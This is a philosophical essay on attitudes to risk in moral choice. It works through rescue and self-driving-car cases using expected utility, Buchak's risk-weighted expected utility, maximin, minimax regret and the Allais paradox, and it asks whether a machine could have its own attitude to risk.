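# Attitudes to Risk in Moral Choice, and Whether a Machine Can Have One of Its Own

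## Moral choice when outcomes are uncertain

People often have to act before they can know how their actions will affect others. A doctor prescribes a drug that may not work; an official sends the only rescue team to one of two accidents. Two people can agree on how good or bad each possible result would be and how likely it is, yet choose differently because one is more willing to gamble. That willingness, or the lack of it, is an attitude to risk. It looks like a matter of taste when someone bets her own money. It looks less like one when somebody else's life is at stake, and less still when the choice is made by a self-driving car whose designers decided in advance how it would weigh chances.

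Moral philosophy has often left out uncertainty about outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, many of the field's best-known thought experiments specify all the facts, as in the trolley problem, where one person will certainly die if the trolley is turned and five will certainly die if it is not.

### A drug that is certain not to be the best

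In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which a physician, Jill, must treat a patient, John, for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows for certain that it is not the best drug for John. The best drug is either B or C, and a fully informed colleague would tell her to use whichever it is. So the rule "do whatever is most likely to be the best act" fails badly here. A has no chance of being the best drug, and B and C have an even chance each. A doctor who followed the rule would prescribe B or C and run an even chance of killing John.

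The reason is easier to see with numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and John's death −100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure. Drugs B and C would each bring 100 half the time and −100 half the time, for an average of 0, while drug A brings 90 either way. A's lead would be even larger if death were given a value below −100, as some may think it should be. Better information could change the verdict. If Jill came to think that B was the cure with probability p, B's average would be 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which is more than 90 only when p is above 0.95. On these numbers, she should still choose A even if she were 90% sure that B was the cure.

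Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has more than one sense. Objectively, Jill ought to prescribe the cure, whichever drug that is. In a second sense, which depends on what she has to go on, she ought to prescribe A. Praise and blame go with this second sense, since we would blame Jill for gambling on B even if she got lucky. One can divide the second sense further into what her beliefs support and what her evidence supports, which differ if she has misread the literature. Attitudes to risk belong with the second sense, because someone who has all the facts faces no risk.

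### Outcomes, probabilities and expected value

The averaging in Jill's case is a calculation of expected value. An outcome is what an act leads to, with everything about it that matters morally, and it can include facts about the act itself, such as who did it and why. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an outcome is. To get an act's expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives the formula for an act with possible outcomes A₁ to Aₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, where V is moral value:

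Expected value = p₁V(A₁) + p₂V(A₂) + … + pₙV(Aₙ)

The term "expected value" is slightly misleading, because the expected value may not be a possible outcome. If a rescue team has an even chance of saving three people or nobody, the expected value is 1.5 lives saved.

Decision theorists often speak of utility, a number assigned to each outcome that is higher when there is more reason to bring that outcome about. Under expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, one ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility. This may differ from choosing the act with the highest expected goodness, because an outcome twice as good as another must have a higher utility but need not have twice the utility. How much caution the theory allows depends heavily on whether utility measures how good an outcome is or only represents a consistent set of preferences.

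These calculations need probabilities, which are sometimes unavailable. Risk, in the sense used here, is a situation in which the chooser does not know the outcome but can assign a probability to each possibility. Writers call situations in which she cannot do this ambiguity or deep uncertainty, though Zhao uses "uncertainty" for any case in which the agent does not know how things will turn out. If a rescue coordinator knows only that the team's chance of saving three people is between 25% and 60%, the expected number saved is between 0.75 and 1.8. If the alternative is to save one person for certain, she cannot tell which option has the higher expected value. Some philosophers hold that there is then no determinate answer about what she ought to do, others that she may do either, and others propose rules that give a definite verdict, often a cautious one. Disliking unknown probabilities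 also differs from disliking risk, since a person may happily bet on a fair coin toss but balk at a bet with unknown odds.

### One for certain, or perhaps three

Jill's case shows why probabilities matter, but it is a poor test of attitudes to risk. Drug A is the safest option and also has the highest expected value, so a cautious doctor and one who is indifferent to risk will both prescribe it. A case can distinguish between them only if the safer option has the lower expected value.

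In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma describes two such cases, both with a machine making the choice. In the first, an artificial rescue coordination centre can send a team to only one of two fatal accidents. At Accident 1, the team is certain to save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. In a variant, the chance of saving the three is only 34%.

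The second case is on a dual carriageway in the UK. A self-driving car in the left lane is approaching a person stumbling at the side of the road, while a car with two passengers approaches from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person trips at the wrong moment and the car kills him. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that the other car is coming fast enough to crash into it, killing both of the other car's passengers. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

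In both cases, Thoma assumes that every life counts the same, so that saving three people is three times as good as saving one, and that the options don't differ in any other morally important way.

| Option | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accident 1 | one saved for certain | 1 life saved |
| Accident 2 | 50% chance of saving three | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 lives saved |
| Accident 2, variant | 34% chance of saving three | 0.34 × 3 = 1.02 lives saved |
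| Stay in lane | 0.3% chance of killing one | 0.003 × 1 = 0.003 deaths |
| Change lanes | 0.1% chance of killing two | 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 deaths |

A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between a gamble and its expected value for certain, so she decides by the last column alone. She has the car change lanes and sends the team to Accident 2, as she would at any chance of success above one in three. A risk-averse chooser prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same expected value. If she is averse enough, she will accept a certain amount smaller than the gamble's expected value, as she does when she picks Accident 1. A risk-seeking chooser prefers a gamble to its expected value for certain. She might send the team to Accident 2 even at a 30% chance of success, which would save only 0.9 people on average.

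Thoma thinks that many people with time to deliberate would pick Accident 1, and that this seems neither irrational nor immoral. She offers this as an intuition, not a survey result, and gives the 34% variant for anyone who does not share it. In that variant, being risk neutral means accepting a 66% chance that everybody dies at both accidents to save an extra 0.02 lives on average. Only someone firmly committed to expected value would call the risk-averse choice a mistake.

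The lane case is less clear. Thoma treats staying in lane as the risk-averse choice because it rules out the worst outcome, two deaths. But it also makes it three times as likely that somebody dies, which most people would not call playing safe. Staying in lane also requires a fairly strong aversion to risk. A chooser who still multiplies by the probabilities, but gives larger losses more than proportional weight, will stay only if two deaths weigh more than three times as much to her as one. Someone with a mild dislike of risk would change lanes, as the risk-neutral chooser would.

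Examples about lives rule out an explanation for caution that is nearly always available when the stakes are money. Someone who takes £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300, which has an expected value of £150, may have a better use for the first £100 than for the next £200. She need not dislike risk as such. Zhao rules out the same explanation in a case about a charity. A game-show contestant has won $50,000 for the charity and can walk away or try a question worth $1 million. She has a 10% chance of getting it right and loses everything if she gets it wrong. Every $5 buys another mosquito net, and the last net does as much good as the first. Trying the question has an expected value of $100,000, twice what she has already won, yet walking away seems permissible. The reason can't be that the extra nets are worth less. Caution that remains even when extra units don't fall in value is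 pure risk aversion.

### How averse is averse?

A coordinator who picks Accident 1 over the 50% gamble in Accident 2 shows that she is risk-averse, but not how risk-averse. The usual measure is the certainty equivalent, the certain amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as a given gamble. The certainty equivalent of Accident 2 is 1.5 lives for a risk-neutral coordinator, 1 for a coordinator who is indifferent between the two accidents, and less than 1 for one who prefers Accident 1. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, so it is 0 for the first coordinator, 0.5 lives for the second and more than 0.5 for the third. In the 34% variant, a coordinator could be indifferent between the accidents with a risk premium of only 0.02 lives.

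The measure works just as well with larger numbers, which are easier to reason about than half a life. Suppose the coordinator has an even chance of saving thirty people or none, an average of fifteen, and finds saving eleven for certain equally good. Her certainty equivalent is eleven, and her premium is four, the number of lives she would give up on average to avoid the gamble.

When the risk premium is calculated as expected value minus certainty equivalent, a positive premium means risk aversion and a negative one means risk seeking. Some studies reverse the sign, so it helps to check which convention they use before comparing figures. If the outcomes are deaths, as on the dual carriageway, they first have to be counted as negative values.

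To find a certainty equivalent, an experimenter holds the gamble fixed and varies the certain amount until the subject switches. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. One task offered a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A subject that switches at 10 is risk-neutral about tokens, and one that already takes the sure payment at 7 is risk-averse. To compare gambles over different goods, Mikaelson and colleagues scaled the premium by the spread of each gamble. They acknowledge that the switching point alone does not show whether a low certainty equivalent comes from an aversion to risk or from each extra token being worth less.

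### What makes the choice a moral one

The calculations so far would look much the same for an investor, but in the moral cases someone other than the person choosing is harmed if the gamble fails. John would die because Jill took a risk, and the people at Accident 1 would die because the coordinator took a chance on Accident 2. Liking a gamble may be a good enough reason to buy a lottery ticket, but it is not obviously a reason one could give to the people put at risk. It is also not obvious that only results count. On some views, a driver who recklessly endangers a pedestrian but misses him has still wronged him, and it is hard to account for that wrong with a theory that scores each outcome without regard to what else might have happened.

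Another difference is that the chooser does not set the values. A coordinator is not permitted to care less about the third victim than about the first, whereas an investor may care less about her second million than about her first. Thoma therefore makes value proportional to the number of lives. This assumption requires adding up lives into one total, which is controversial, as Zhao grants. It also leaves out fairness. Suppose that harm to one of two people is unavoidable and would be equally bad whichever of them suffered it. Tossing a coin between them then has the same expected value as picking one, but it seems fairer. Thoma sets that problem aside, and in the rescue case she assumes that the centre cannot randomise.

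Many people think some acts are wrong whatever their expected value, especially killing an innocent person. Philosophers call such prohibitions constraints, and they are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A constraint cannot sensibly forbid every act that carries some chance of killing, because even driving a friend to the airport carries one. A natural repair is to permit an act if the chance of killing an innocent person stays below a threshold of, say, 0.1%. Jackson and Michael Smith devised a case that poses a problem for this rule. Each of two skiers is about to set off an avalanche that will kill the ten people below him, who can be saved only by shooting him. Shooting a skier is permissible if he means to kill them, but not if he is oblivious. Suppose each skier has an independent 0.08% chance of being oblivious. The risk in shooting either one is below the threshold, but the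 chance that at least one is oblivious is about 0.16%, which is above it. The rule therefore has the implausible result that a marksman may shoot both skiers with two bullets, one at a time, but not with a single bullet.

Another approach is to build the constraint into the utilities. Suppose the value of saving lives is capped at 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. This handles small risks better than a flat prohibition does, though someone still has to choose the numbers.

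Zhao leaves constraints out by considering only choices in which no option breaks one. Thoma's assumption that all else is equal has a similar purpose. It holds in the rescue case, where the team harms nobody wherever it goes, but is harder to maintain in the driving case. The rescue case is therefore the cleaner test of attitudes to risk. Someone who wants the car to stay in its lane may not be averse to risk at all. She may feel that swerving into the path of two people is doing something to them, while carrying on past a stumbling pedestrian is not, or not to the same degree.

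Suppose, then, that one coordinator sends the team to Accident 1 and another to Accident 2. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and both value every victim's life equally. Do they differ in how they value the outcomes, or in how they weigh the chances? Is one of them irrational? If they could ask the victims, should they adopt the victims' attitude to risk in place of their own? Would it matter if one coordinator were an authority that decides hundreds of such cases at once? If the coordinator is a machine, somebody has to decide which attitude to give it. Making that decision requires some knowledge of how people and existing machines choose, but it doesn't settle what would make the attitude the machine's own and not just its makers'.

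## How an attitude to risk enters the evaluation of an act

To choose between the two accidents, each coordinator has to turn values and probabilities into a ranking, and she can be cautious at several points. She may think that the third life saved is worth less than the first. She may score outcomes on a scale that flattens out as they improve, or give better outcomes less weight than their probabilities. If she has no probabilities, she may judge each option by its worst outcome. Any of these could lead her to send the team to Accident 1, but they lead to different choices in other cases, and thinking the third life worth less is not an attitude to risk. The scores below for the rescue and lane cases were calculated for this report by applying each rule to Thoma's figures.

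### When extra units are worth less

Expected utility theory represents the fact that each extra unit is worth less than the last with a utility function that flattens out. If a person's utility is the square root of the number of pounds they receive, £100 for certain has a utility of 10, while a 50% chance of £300 has an expected utility of half of 17.3, or about 8.7.

A person can prefer a guaranteed good to a gamble because of her attitude to risk, or because more of the good would be worth less to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worthless to her, and she need not mind risk at all. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but she is purely risk-averse and would give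 up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at something very valuable.

The idea that each further life saved is worth less is a poor explanation for choosing Accident 1. On that explanation, saving one person for certain is better than a 50% chance of saving three only if saving three is less than twice as good as saving one, so the second and third victims together must count for less than the first. On the road, staying in lane requires the second death to be more than twice as bad as the first. There might sometimes be a reason to think so, such as when two deaths would leave a child without parents, but someone who gives that outcome special value can still be risk-neutral. In Thoma's cases every life counts the same, so the person choosing has no such reason.

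### Two readings of utility

Whether expected utility theory leaves room for pure risk aversion depends on what the utility numbers mean. On the substantive reading, utility measures how good an outcome is. If saving three lives is three times as good as saving one, it has three times the utility, and a coordinator who maximises expected utility must go to Accident 2. The theory then permits caution only where each further gain adds less value than the one before. Thoma finds this reading among both designers of artificial agents and moral philosophers who use the theory.

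On the formal reading, utility is whatever set of numbers represents a person's preferences, provided those preferences are consistent. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for consistency. A person must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not run in a circle. If she ranks one gamble between two others, she must find it exactly as good as some mixture of those two. And mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not change which of them she prefers. Someone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Her preferences fix that function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

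These utilities are derived from a coordinator's choices, so they reflect her attitude to risk. Suppose she is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 58% chance of saving three. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and saving three has a utility of 1, saving one must have a utility of 0.58. She may still believe that saving one is only a third as good as saving three. On the formal reading, that belief is consistent with her choices because the 0.58 does not measure goodness.

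A utility equal to the square root of the number of lives saved fits her indifference. On that scale, Accident 1 scores 1 and the 50% chance of saving three lives scores half of 1.73, or 0.87, so she picks Accident 1. Her certainty equivalent for the gamble is 0.75 lives, half its expected value of 1.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral decision-making notes that even a total utilitarian, who thinks an outcome is exactly as good as the total welfare in it, could adopt such a curve.

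The lane case needs a steeper curve, because staying in lane scores better only if two deaths count as more than three times as bad as one. If badness grows with the square of the number of deaths, two deaths are four times as bad as one, and staying in lane scores −0.003 against −0.004 for changing lanes. A power of 1.5 also expresses an aversion to multiple deaths, but it makes two deaths only 2.8 times as bad as one, so the car should change lanes.

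A curved scale also makes it matter whether the coordinator counts people her decision doesn't affect. Suppose she takes the square root of the number of people left alive, and counts 96 neighbours who are safe whatever she does along with the four accident victims. Sending the team to Accident 1 leaves 97 people alive, for a score of 9.849. Sending it to Accident 2 leaves 99 or 96, for an average score of 9.874, so she now chooses Accident 2.

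Curved utility causes a related problem with money, because a curve that bends enough to explain caution about small sums also implies absurd caution about large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem of Matthew Rabin's that shows this. If an expected utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 no matter how rich she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

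### A separate function for risk

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), Lara Buchak represents the attitude to risk with a separate function. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, builds on an unfamiliar way of calculating ordinary expected utility. The calculation ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, starts with the utility of the worst, which is the least the chooser can get, and adds each improvement in utility multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. In the rescue gamble, the worst outcome is that nobody survives, and there is a 50% chance of saving three more lives, so the total is 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, as before.

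Buchak changes only the weights. Instead of multiplying an improvement by its probability p, the chooser multiplies it by r(p), where r is her risk function. With outcomes x₁ (the worst) to xₙ (the best), and Pᵢ for the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xᵢ, the formula is:

Risk-weighted expected utility = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The risk function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

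Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, so a risk-neutral person narrowly prefers it. If r(p) = p², the weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.01 shrink to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, and the start-up scores 3.10. If r(p) = √p, they grow to 0.89, 0.55 and 0.10, and it scores 4.88. The stable job scores 4 either way, since it has no uncertain improvements to reweight.

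Buchak calls a person risk-avoidant if her risk function r(p) is convex, like p², so that the less likely a benefit is, the less it counts relative to its probability. She calls a person risk-inclined if the function is concave, like √p. As a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, an outcome's contribution under her theory depends on the rest of the gamble. Under expected utility theory, by contrast, a 50% chance of a million dollars adds the same amount to any gamble that contains it. Under Buchak's theory, a 20% chance of the million may also be worth more than twice as much as a 10% chance. If r(p) = p² and there is nothing else to win, it is worth four times as much.

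*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) ranks gambles over moral value with the same formula. One way to use it is to set utility equal to moral value and let the risk function, r, represent all of the coordinator's caution. Saving three people can then remain exactly three times as good as saving one.

### Two cautious rules that disagree

A coordinator with r(p) = p² values a 50% chance of saving three people at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. This is less than the 1 she gives to saving one person for certain, so she picks Accident 1. She would switch if the chance of saving the three rose to 58%.

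The same risk function can be applied to the car's choice. If the car changes lanes, the worst outcome is two deaths, and there is a 99.9% chance of no deaths. This option scores −2 + 0.999² × 2, or about −0.0040. If the car stays in lane, the worst outcome is one death, and there is a 99.7% chance of no deaths. This option scores −1 + 0.997² × 1, or about −0.0060. Changing lanes scores higher, so the car changes lanes, as a risk-neutral car would.

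Another convex function, r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), gives a different result. The table shows the scores under both functions, as well as under a risk-neutral function and a risk-inclined function.

| Risk function | Accident 1 | Accident 2 | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (risk-neutral) | 1 | 1.50 | −0.0030 | −0.0020 |
| r(p) = p² (risk-avoidant) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.0060 | −0.0040 |
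| r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) (risk-avoidant) | 1 | 0.88 | −0.055 | −0.063 |
| r(p) = √p (risk-inclined) | 1 | 2.12 | −0.0015 | −0.0010 |

Under both risk-avoidant functions, the team should go to Accident 1, but only under 1 − √(1 − p) should the car stay in its lane, because the two functions weight rare disasters differently. In a gamble between harm and no harm, a harm with probability q gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − q). With r(p) = p², that weight is roughly 2q when q is small. The pedestrian's and the passengers' chances of dying both count about double, so their ratio hardly changes. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), the weight is √q. The pedestrian is three times as likely to die as the passengers, but his death gets only 1.7 times the weight of theirs, which isn't enough to offset the second passenger's death.

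In general, a car that counts all deaths equally will stay in its lane only if a 0.3% chance of harm weighs less than twice as much as a 0.1% chance. The larger chance weighs three times as much for a risk-neutral car and at least three times as much for a risk-inclined one, so only some risk-averse cars meet the condition.

"Risk-averse" therefore covers more than one rule, and an engineer told to build a risk-averse car would still not know which lane it should take. The rules also have no fixed order from less to more cautious. Of the two functions, p² is the more cautious in the rescue case, where it gives the gamble the lower score, but the less cautious on the road. The two curves cross at a probability of about 62%. Below that, p² gives an uncertain benefit less weight, and above it 1 − √(1 − p) does.

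The risk-inclined function √p doubles the value of a 25% chance. A coordinator who used it would send the team to Accident 2 at any chance of success above one in nine. At a 12% chance, she would give up a certain rescue to save an average of 0.36 lives.

### Caution in the outcomes or in the spread

Some philosophers keep expected utility theory and describe the outcomes more fully. If the coordinator gambles on Accident 2 and loses, nobody survives and she has also passed up a certain rescue. If having passed it up makes this outcome worse by the equivalent of more than one life, the gamble's expected value falls below 1 and a risk-neutral coordinator will choose Accident 1. The same approach helps little with the car, which has no option that is certain to save everyone. If every death that the car could have avoided by choosing the other lane carried the same extra penalty, staying would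 look even worse, because it is more likely to incur the penalty.

Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have developed a systematic account of how an outcome's value can depend on what else might have happened. In other work, also covered by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allow that people can value chances themselves. On that view a person can maximise expected desirability and still dislike risk, because a 50% chance of a good need not be half as desirable as the good.

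The French economist Maurice Allais instead proposed adjusting a gamble's expected utility for how spread out and how lopsided its outcomes are. A crude version of this idea subtracts the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, from the expected value. The rescue gamble has an expected value of 1.5 lives and a standard deviation of 1.5, so it scores 0 and the coordinator chooses Accident 1. In the lane case, staying scores −0.058 and changing scores −0.065, so the car stays. But the crude version has a serious flaw, because it can reject a chance of saving people that has no downside. A 1% chance of saving three people has an expected value of 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.30, so it scores −0.27. Keeping the team at the station and saving nobody scores 0, so the coordinator would prefer that. Buchak's formula can't give that result, because it never subtracts anything for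 a possible improvement.

### Choosing without probabilities

All these rules need probabilities. The simplest cautious rule that doesn't is maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. Under maximin, the team goes to Accident 1, where at worst it saves one person, and the car stays in its lane, where at worst one person dies. To apply the rule, a chooser only has to rank the outcomes, not measure how much better one is than another.

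But maximin ignores the probabilities even when she knows something about them. The team would go to Accident 1 even if the chance of saving the three were 99%, and the car would stay in its lane even if the pedestrian were almost certain to fall in front of it. Maximin also leaves a coordinator indifferent between a 10% and a 90% chance of saving three people, since the worst outcome is the same.

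Maximin is the limiting case of a risk function that equals 0 at every probability below 1, and it is indifferent between gambles whose worst outcomes are equally bad. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, removes this indifference by letting the risk function rise to infinity as the probability approaches 1. The worst outcome still takes absolute priority, but the other outcomes now break ties. A coordinator with such a function would prefer the 90% chance to the 10% chance, but she would still pick Accident 1 over a 99% chance of saving three.

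The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the worst and best cases. The chooser picks a number α between 0 and 1 for her optimism and scores each act as follows:

Hurwicz score = (1 − α) × worst outcome + α × best outcome

Accident 2 scores 3α, so she sends the team there if α is above one third. On the road, the best outcome of both options is that nobody dies, so the choice depends only on their worst outcomes, and the car stays in its lane at any α below 1. A strong optimist would therefore gamble with the rescue team but still keep the car in its lane. Hurwicz's rule leaves out how likely the best and worst outcomes are, as well as all the outcomes between them.

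Other rules use rough estimates of the probabilities. One of them, Γ-maximin, ranks options by their lowest expected value. If the chance of saving the three is between 25% and 60%, the expected number saved is between 0.75 and 1.8, and a coordinator who follows Γ-maximin picks Accident 1. If the range were 40% to 60%, the lowest expected value would be 1.2 and she would pick Accident 2, whereas under plain maximin she would still send the team to Accident 1.

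A less pessimistic coordinator can use a rule called α-maximin, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values, as Hurwicz did with the worst and best outcomes. With the range of 25% to 60%, she picks Accident 2 if the highest value gets a weight above about 24%. Buchak points out that a person can combine any such weight with any attitude to risk. If the coordinator also has r(p) = p², her scores for Accident 2 run from 0.19 to 1.08, and she picks it only if the highest score gets a weight above about 91%.

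Precautionary principles extend the same concern with bad outcomes to public policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two influential versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, cost-effective measures should not be postponed for lack of full scientific certainty. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by calling for precautionary measures and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Neither version is yet a rule for ranking acts, because neither specifies how much precaution to take or how to weigh it against its drawbacks.

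One possible rule is to use maximin, but only in suitable conditions. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, requires that the chooser have no reliable probabilities, that she care relatively little about gains above the minimum she can guarantee, that the options she rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and that the threats be realistic. Thoma's cases fail the first condition because the probabilities are known. Even if they were unknown, a coordinator could hardly claim to care little about two more lives. Gardiner's principle therefore can't justify choosing Accident 1, even if that choice looks cautious.

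Another candidate is minimax regret. For each possible outcome, the chooser works out how far each option falls short of the best one, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the coordinator picks Accident 1 when the other rescue would have succeeded, she falls short by two lives. If she picks Accident 2 and the rescue fails, she falls short by one. Under minimax regret, she therefore sends the team to Accident 2, even if the chance of success there is tiny. The car stays in its lane under the same rule, because its largest shortfall there is one life instead of two.

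Philosophers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret better captures precaution. Sven Ove Hansson, who favours maximin, gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is a dead lake with poisoned water. Minimax regret recommends adding the iron acetate, because the largest possible regret comes from failing to save a lake that could have survived.

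People can also have different reasons for considering only the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes a pessimistic response to missing probabilities from the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention. A regulator with the first reason would stop considering only the worst case once she had good probabilities, but one with the second would not.

### What choices can reveal

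Since several sources of caution can lead to the same act, a single choice gives little evidence of which one is at work. A long series of choices may not help either, if they are all of the same kind. Suppose one coordinator maximises expected utility with a square-root curve, while another values all lives equally but has r(p) = p². If both are offered a chance p of saving n people and otherwise nobody, the first gives this a utility of p√n, which equals the utility of saving p²n people for certain. The second values it at p²n. Their certainty equivalents are the same for every p and n, so no experiment confined to such gambles can tell them apart. The token task that Mikaelson and colleagues gave to language models has this form, and both coordinators would value a 50% chance of 20 tokens at exactly 5 tokens.

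A gamble with three outcomes can separate them. Suppose the chance of saving the three people at Accident 2 is now 60%. Wherever the team is heading, an urgent call has an 80% chance of diverting it to a third accident, where it is certain to save one person. If the team sets out for Accident 1, it will save one person whatever happens. If it sets out for Accident 2, it has an 80% chance of saving one, a 12% chance of saving three and an 8% chance of saving nobody. A second version of the case differs only in that the urgent call is a false alarm, so a diverted team saves nobody.

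An expected utility maximiser must make the same choice in both versions, because a diverted team achieves the same result whichever accident it set out for. The square-root coordinator picks Accident 2 both times, by 1.008 to 1 and then by 0.208 to 0.200. The coordinator with r(p) = p² prefers Accident 1 in the first version, by 1 to 0.875, because it guarantees a rescue. In the second version neither accident guarantees a rescue, and she prefers Accident 2, by 0.043 to 0.040. Whether or not this reversal is rational, it has the same structure as the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between money gambles that Allais published in 1953.

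Attitudes to unknown probabilities need a different test. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When a winning bet pays $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second that they think it is more likely. Neither a curved utility function nor a risk function can explain both preferences. Each bet wins either $100 or nothing, so anyone who has definite probabilities and prefers a better chance of winning will take the likelier bet.

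In principle, a full enough set of choices can separate the remaining elements. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms of Buchak's theory, they fix her probabilities and risk function uniquely, and her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. This works only if the observer knows which outcomes the person distinguishes. A coordinator who switches between the two versions of the diverted team might have a risk function, or she might maximise expected utility and think it worse to save nobody when a certain rescue was available. An observer who is free to add such distinctions after each choice can make almost any behaviour fit expected utility theory.

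The observer also needs to know what probabilities the chooser used. Suppose a car can estimate only that changing lanes carries a chance of collision between 0.05% and 0.2%. Changing lanes would then cause between 0.001 and 0.004 deaths on average, against 0.003 for staying. A car that is neutral about risk but follows Γ-maximin will stay, and an observer who assumed it used a definite probability of 0.1% would mistake it for risk-averse.

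Philosophers disagree about whether anything besides choices could settle such cases. If utility only summarizes preferences, there is nothing more to find out. But if it measures something real, such as how good a person thinks an outcome is, she may know it directly. A coordinator's sincere statement that every life counts the same would then be evidence that her caution comes from how she treats risk rather than how she values lives.

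## Whether rationality permits more than one attitude to risk

On the formal reading of utility, expected utility theory counts both coordinators as rational. For one, each further life saved adds less utility than the last, while for the other each adds the same amount, and each coordinator maximises her own expected utility. The theory does not allow the choices of the coordinator with r(p) = p², who switched between accidents depending on what a diverted team would achieve. No assignment of utilities to numbers of lives saved fits both of her choices, so either she is irrational or expected utility theory is too strict.

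### The sure-thing principle

In 1954 Leonard Savage published axioms for expected utility theory that let each person supply her own probabilities. The disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result when some event happens, replacing that result with another shared one should not change which option a person prefers.

The choices Allais described violate this principle. The options, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in dollars, are easiest to compare as prizes in a lottery with 100 tickets.

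| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 99% gamble | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 11% chance of $1 million | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer the sure million to the 99% gamble, and the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. But the top two rows differ from the bottom two only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same under both options. Under the sure-thing principle, anyone who takes the sure million must also take the 11% chance of $1 million.

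No utilities for the three prizes fit both common choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x. Preferring the sure million requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be less than 1.1. Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be more than 1.1.

The case for the principle is strong. Suppose someone draws the ticket and reveals only whether its number is above 89. If it isn't, the chooser has nothing left to decide. If it is, she faces the same decision in both pairs, between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Whichever she would choose then, it is hard to see why she should plan to choose it in one pair and not in the other.

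Savage made the common choices at first. When he saw the conflict, he kept his preference for the sure prize and reversed the other one. *On rereading Savage* (2021) objects that he had no rational basis for the reversal, because he kept the sure prize out of aversion to risk, which plays no part in his axioms. The paper also defends the principle. It conjectures, rather than shows by experiment, that rational people would seldom violate the principle if they clearly understood that a single draw settles both bets.

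Three claims conflict here: that people who make the common choices can be rational, that they care only about the money in the results, and that rationality requires everyone to obey the sure-thing principle. Savage concluded that his first choices had been a mistake. Other defenders of expected utility theory deny that people care only about the money. Buchak rejects the sure-thing principle.

### Belief, desire and a third ingredient

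The textbook chapter *Risk* gives a simple argument for maximising expected utility. A good decision rule should take account of every outcome an act might have and give likelier outcomes proportionally greater weight. Buchak's theory also takes account of every outcome, but she denies that the weights must be proportional to the probabilities.

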